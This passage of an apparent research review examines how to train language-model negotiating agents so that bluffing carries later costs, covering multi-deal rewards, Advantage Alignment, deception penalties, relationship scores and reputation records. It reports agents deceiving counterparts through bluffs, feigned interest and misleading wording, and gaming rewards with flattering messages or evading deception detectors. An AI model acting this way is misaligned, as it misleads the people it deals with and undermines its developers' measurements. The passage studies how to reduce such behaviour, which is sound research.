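| Fan and colleagues, shoppers | The shop's reputation | Yes, by buying less | Money at the end of the year |
| Ying and colleagues, clients | The bidder's revised strategy | No | Winning the tender |
| Soltes and Jung, customers | Not reported | Not reported | Profit over the year |
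| Soltes and Jung, rivals | Knowledge of rivals' prices | Yes, by cutting prices | Profit over the year |
| Piche and colleagues, retaliating partner | The record of earlier rounds | Yes, by demanding more | Points over the whole game |

Shoppers in the e-commerce simulation can reduce a shop's sales through its reputation, but suppliers cannot. Returned or cancelled orders lower the shop's reputation, which acts as a multiplier on sales. A shop with the worst reputation gets 15 per cent of the demand it would have with the best. Charging 30 per cent more than the market reference price increases returns by 50 per cent.

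High prices were still profitable for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its pricing added about 4.5 percentage points to its return rate, the second-largest increase of any model, yet it finished the year with the most money. Under the simulation's formula, those extra returns would lower a reputation multiplier that can reach 100 per cent by less than 3 points. A counterpart's response therefore has to outweigh the immediate gain to encourage restraint.

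Half of the models raised their return rates by less than one percentage point. This could be restraint, but high prices also lose sales immediately, so we can't attribute it to concern for reputation. The shops also sell at posted prices, so their customers can't haggle or catch a bluff.

The clearest case of restraint is the agent that Piche and colleagues trained against a retaliating partner. But that partner could spot any lie at the end of the round, whereas a supplier can't check a buyer's budget that way. None of these experiments combined haggling over hidden limits, a counterpart who changes later terms based on how it was treated earlier, and an agent whose objective includes those later deals.

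## Which changes to reward or training make later costs count?

The most direct way to make an agent weigh the later consequences of its tactics is to train it over several deals with a counterpart who remembers and responds. No published study appears to have done this with language models that haggle over hidden limits, though Piche and colleagues came close with their coin game. Researchers have also tried substitutes within a single deal, such as penalizing deception or scoring the relationship. These change how agents behave, but an agent can often avoid the penalty or earn a good score and still profit from hard tactics.

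### Several deals in one episode

Instead of ending after one order, an episode could cover a year of orders from the same supplier. The agent would keep a record of past orders, the supplier would adjust its terms to how the agent had treated it, and the reward would be a discounted sum:

R = r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first deal, r₂ that of the second, and δ the continuation probability. If a bluff in the first deal makes the supplier wary, r₂ and all the later terms shrink, and so does R.

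The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which move caused which result. In the earlier example, with δ at 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance of discovery, a single bluff lowers an otherwise honest agent's expected total from 50 points to 43. The signal is much weaker for an agent that starts training with a habit of bluffing. If it deals honestly once and then goes back to bluffing, it can expect 5 + 0.9 × 37.3, or about 38.5 points, compared with 37.3 if it bluffs from the start. The gain is small because the supplier will probably catch a later bluff anyway.

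The benefit of one honest deal is hard to detect because totals also vary for other reasons. Suppose the value of each deal has a standard deviation of 3 points because some products offer more surplus than others. The discounted total then has a standard deviation of about 7. The training algorithm would need more than 200 episodes of each kind before the benefit of one honest deal reached twice its standard error. In single-deal training, the bluff's immediate gain of 2 points reaches twice its standard error after about 18 episodes of each kind.

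A lower discount factor reduces the noise but also gives less weight to later harm. Piche and colleagues describe this trade-off in their training, where they tried factors of 0.9 and 0.96. They also reduced the noise by running groups of complete games with the same sequence of hands and comparing each result with the average of the others in its group, which largely cancelled out differences in luck. Without this step, the agents in their coin game averaged about 27 points a round instead of 41. A developer could do the same in bargaining by replaying one series of products and price limits many times with the same simulated supplier.

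Another option is to assign credit in hindsight. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to role-play social situations, including negotiations. After each practice conversation, GPT-4o rated how much each message had contributed to the result. With this training, the model scored 7.21 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the harder scenarios, compared with 5.61 when every message received the same credit and 6.76 after imitation training alone. A model could review a year of orders in the same way and trace a price rise to an old bluff, although it might pick the wrong message. Yu and colleagues tested the method only within single conversations.

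Training on long episodes also takes a lot of compute. Piche and colleagues chose a simple coin game partly because the longer conversations in games like Deal or No Deal require too much compute, and each run on ten rounds of coins still took about 48 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Recent negotiation training still covers only one deal at a time. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), sellers learn to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues, but each episode is a single contract and the buyer is a frozen model. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links social encounters and gives the characters a memory of earlier ones, but it tests existing models rather than training them. Agents with a simple form of memory achieved their goals less well as the encounters went on.

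### Learning rules that anticipate the other side's response

A reward covering several rounds wasn't enough to prevent greed in the coin game, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't account for how the partner will learn from the agent's behaviour. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a method that does, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent calculates how a change in its own behaviour would affect its partner's next round of learning, and selects changes that steer the partner towards cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But the computation required grows with the square of the model's size, which makes LOLA impractical for language models with billions of parameters.

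Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper rule with a similar effect. An advantage is the amount by which a move turned out better or worse than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment uses

C = A + β × γ × S × B

where B is the partner's advantage from the same move, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a greedy demand gains the agent 2 points and costs its partner 3. If the agent has done well so far and S is 4, the credit is 2 + 0.9 × 4 × (−3) = −8.8, and training discourages the demand. If the agent has done badly and S is −4, the credit is 12.8, and training encourages it. The agent therefore learns to be considerate while the relationship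 is going well and to retaliate when it isn't.

Piche and colleagues applied the rule to language models. In their version of Duque and colleagues' negotiation game, two players divide hats, books and balls over ten rounds. Items of each kind are worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players know all the values. The players can't send messages, and each states only how many of each kind of item it wants. If the demands exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the demands. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 points a round when playing copies of themselves, about 86 per cent of the maximum, while agents that always demanded everything averaged 82.5.

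The coin game adds messages and private hands. The table gives average points per round for three agents, including one rewarded for the sum of both players' points.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against the greedy agent | Greedy agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only (the greedy agent) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

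Rewarding an agent for the sum of both players' points produced almost perfect cooperation, but a greedy partner could exploit the agent. Few principals would want it to negotiate for them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment achieved smaller joint gains but were better protected against exploitation.

Advantage Alignment didn't stop agents from exploiting partners who never retaliate. In the game with hats, books and balls, its agents scored 134 points a round against players programmed always to cooperate, who scored about 103. The rule teaches restraint towards partners who respond, so it would give little protection to a supplier who quietly accepts bad terms.

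The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. Olmo 3, a model from another family, began to produce malformed text in all three of its runs. When β was too large, agents learned to raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The method also requires the partner's advantages during training. A developer can get these from a simulated partner, but a real supplier won't disclose how much it gained from each deal.

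Training with varied partners might achieve the same thing without a special rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against many different partners, so each agent had to work out during play whom it was facing and adapt. They report that the agents learned to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning. Chawla and colleagues had found that training against a changing mix of partners was unstable in Deal or No Deal, so the approach may depend on agents that can learn quickly within an episode.

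### A penalty for misleading the counterpart

A penalty for deception avoids the problem of tracing an old bluff through later deals, because the cost arrives in the same episode. The developer needs a way to detect the deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed to measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. They call this belief misalignment:

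M = (distance from the truth after the conversation − distance from the truth before it) / n

The truth is a list of facts, each marked 1 or 0. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the dialogue, and the distance is the sum of the gaps between those beliefs and the marks. M is the change in distance divided by n, the number of messages the speaker sent. If a house buyer starts out wrong about one of five features and is wrong about three after four messages from the seller, M is (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5.

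Belief misalignment can detect deception that contains no false statement. For example, a sales agent never claims that a laptop has a touchscreen but praises its "responsive panel", so the customer believes it has one. The measure can also detect feigned interest, as when a country that mainly wants irrigation water pretends to care most about hydropower, then concedes on fishing rights and release schedules and keeps all its irrigation. Belief misalignment was 0.72 in that conversation, although only 20 per cent of the country's messages counted as false. Across 60 dialogues, the measure's correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages.

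Abdulhai and colleagues used Deal or No Deal as one of four tasks to test existing models. Without special instructions, the eight models' average deception scores in that game ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models to maximise their points "at all costs" raised the score of seven of the eight, although the paper's main text describes this instruction as reducing deception. Telling them to be honest while also trying to maximise points raised the score of all seven models with reported results. The mention of points may explain this rise, since the standard prompt didn't emphasise them. In either case, asking for honesty in the prompt was no substitute for training.

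All of the researchers' fine-tuning results come from a task in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which they tested on dialogues held out of training. They didn't train any model on Deal or No Deal.

| Model or training method | Aim of training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | No further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
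| Llama instruction-tuned model | No further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | Copy sample dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation, filtered | Copy selected dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO | More task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO | Less deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO | Both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE | Less deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO learns from examples marked as good or bad, and PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Abdulhai and colleagues claim a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for the PPO model. They say the improvement came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40.

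Honesty may not have caused that fall. The KTO model trained only for task reward also scored 0.40, so something else in the reinforcement learning may have hurt performance. Imitating selected dialogues roughly halved the instruction-tuned model's misalignment score while barely reducing its reward, so it looks like the better choice for a principal who cares about both.

The percentage also depends on how the researchers scaled the measure. Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a buyer whose beliefs were as accurate after the conversation as before it would score about 0.67. In that case, the average buyer would have ended up better informed even with the untrained models. The PPO model clearly did better on the measure, but it didn't necessarily tell 77.6 per cent fewer lies.

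Penalising misalignment would cause a further problem in haggling, where the most important fact is the agent's reservation price. A buyer that announces its $56 budget moves the seller's beliefs closer to the truth and lowers its own misalignment score. Training to minimise that score would therefore teach the buyer to reveal its limit, as the untrained cologne buyer did. A developer could avoid this by penalising only increases in misalignment, so that silence and disclosure both score 0. The agent might still learn to mislead in ways that the model estimating the listener's beliefs doesn't detect. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same measure and didn't report testing the trained models with people.

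### How large should the penalty be?

In the example above, a bluff gains 2 points now but loses 9 in expected later value. Any penalty above 2 is enough to deter it in single-deal training, but a penalty of 9 makes its score equal its long-run value to the principal. A bluff that gained 6 points would still raise the agent's score under a penalty of 3, but would lower it under a penalty of 9.

At this continuation probability, a penalty equal to the principal's expected loss is 18 times the chance of discovery. If counterparts discover only one bluff in ten, the penalty is 1.8, and a bluff that gains 2 still leaves the agent ahead. A developer who wants an agent to be honest about things that nobody can check must therefore set the penalty above the principal's expected loss.

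Detection errors also raise the penalty needed. Suppose a judge flags 60 per cent of bluffs but also 20 per cent of honest conversations. Bluffing then raises the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points. The penalty must therefore exceed 5 to deter a gain of 2, and must be 22.5 to reflect the bluff's full harm. At 22.5, honest conversations would lose an average of 4.5 points each, nearly the whole value of an honest deal. An agent might respond by saying as little as possible, and so miss trades that depend on sharing information.

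### A score for the relationship

A developer can also reward an agent directly for ending on good terms with the other side. Yu and colleagues tested this in SOTOPIA, an environment where two characters with private goals hold a conversation and a language model scores the result on seven dimensions, including goal completion and the characters' relationship. They trained the same Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on the harder scenarios.

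| Reward | Goal completion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reward | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal completion | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Knowledge seeking | 6.93 | 2.56 |
| Average of all three | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Training for the relationship alone did as much for goal completion as training for goals alone, and it also raised the relationship score, which training for goals left unchanged. The two aims therefore didn't conflict in these scenarios. However, many of the scenarios involved collaboration or persuasion, where agents have more to gain from getting on well than they do in a dispute over price.

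Training with the combined reward rather than the goal-only reward raised goal completion by 0.60 points when GPT-4o did the scoring, but by only 0.09 (5.89 compared with 5.80) when people did. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent hadn't merely learned to get high scores from one particular judge, because the improvement held with five judges and five partners. But those judges were all language models and could all reward the same pleasant phrases.

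An agent can also get a high relationship score while treating the other side badly. Suppose the reward is the value of the deal plus twice the counterpart's rating. A friendly message raises the rating by one point without reducing the deal value, so the reward rises by 2. Giving up one point of deal value raises the rating by only 0.2, so the reward falls by 0.6. The agent learns to send friendly messages instead of making concessions. This kind of reward could teach an agent the style of "Therapist 2.0" without any instructions.

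A lie can even earn a higher score, as it would have done with a satisfaction rating in the fruit experiment by Gratch and colleagues. The method Yu and colleagues use has a similar weakness. It credits each message for its contribution to the result of a negotiation, and they note that a misleading claim can improve an agent's result. None of the three dimensions in their reward measures honesty.

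Ratings would be more informative if developers collected them later, after customers had time to compare prices. A repeat order is also harder to win with pleasant words alone. But a score that arrives months after the deal brings back the delay and noise that the developer was trying to avoid. Yu and colleagues couldn't collect later ratings, because their relationship score is a judgment made at the end of one conversation and the characters never meet again.

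### Records that make bluffs easier to discover

The remaining measures change what happens to an agent after a deal. In the shared example, if the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each deal, an agent does better by being honest than by bluffing once the chance of discovery exceeds about 11 per cent. Auditors who exposed one bluff in eight would be enough. If the relationship had only a 50 per cent chance of continuing, auditors would have to expose every bluff.

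AI agents are unusually easy to audit because they leave written records, whereas a person's true limit may exist only in their head. The trained cologne buyer's budget was in its instructions and its private reasoning, so an auditor with access to both could confirm in seconds that it was bluffing. Principals would have to agree to this access, and they might reasonably fear that their real limits would leak to suppliers.

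Reputation systems spread the news to people who haven't dealt with the agent before. A seller who meets each customer only once has a continuation probability of 0 with any of them, but if the next customer can see how the last one fared, the seller faces much the same incentives as in a long relationship. One of the scoring methods that Sarker and colleagues tested adapts the Beta Reputation System, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. In its basic form, a party with g good acts and b bad acts on record has a score of

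(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A newcomer's score starts at 0.5. One exposed lie lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.5 for an agent with one good act, but only from 0.95 to about 0.90 for an agent with 18. Because an established agent loses much less from a lie than a new one, it is easier to build a good record and then exploit it with one large deception, as Sobel's theory predicts. A system can counter this by giving more weight to recent acts or to acts with more money at stake.

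The formula also shows why identity records matter, because any agent whose score falls below 0.5 would do better to return under a new name. The record should belong to the principal or the model's developer rather than to one running copy. Otherwise, a company could send a fresh copy to every negotiation.

Reputation systems need someone to establish what happened, but a platform that hosts a negotiation usually can't tell whether a stated limit was true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on reputation penalties for language-model agents in marketplaces, is named for this problem. Without reliable facts, a system may reward appearances, such as the consistency that Sarker and colleagues' agents valued.

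Better records alone don't change an agent that has already learned to bluff. If each training episode ended with the deal, the agent will keep bluffing however often people catch it. But its principal loses business when the records expose the bluffing, and then has a reason to choose another agent or pay for different training. Developers can also use the records to estimate how often bluffs are discovered and what losses follow, which they need to know to set a realistic penalty.

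### Principals who won't deal again

A principal who expects only one deal may not want these changes. For a traveller buying a souvenir, the later cost of a bluff is 0, and in the shared example an honest agent earns 5 points instead of 7. A traveller who can choose between agents and cares only about the price will choose the one that bluffs.

One answer is to adjust the penalty for bluffing to the relationship. In the example, the full penalty for a bluff is 2 × p × δ / (1 − δ). With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty is 9 when δ is 0.9, 1 when δ is 0.5, and 0 when there is no later deal. An agent trained this way would bluff strangers and deal honestly with regular suppliers, provided it could tell them apart. This would serve its principal well but would not protect strangers any better than before.

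A developer may have its own reasons to discourage bluffing. If customers who catch one copy of a model bluffing come to distrust the others, the bluff can lose those copies more than it gains. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of principals bears that loss even if each principal deals only once, so it could reasonably set a penalty that no principal making a single deal would choose.

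A principal who deals with a counterpart only once can also gain from an agent known to be honest. For example, telling the seller that delivery matters helps the rice buyer only if the seller believes it. The seller would need to check the agent's record, since a bluffing agent could say the same thing.
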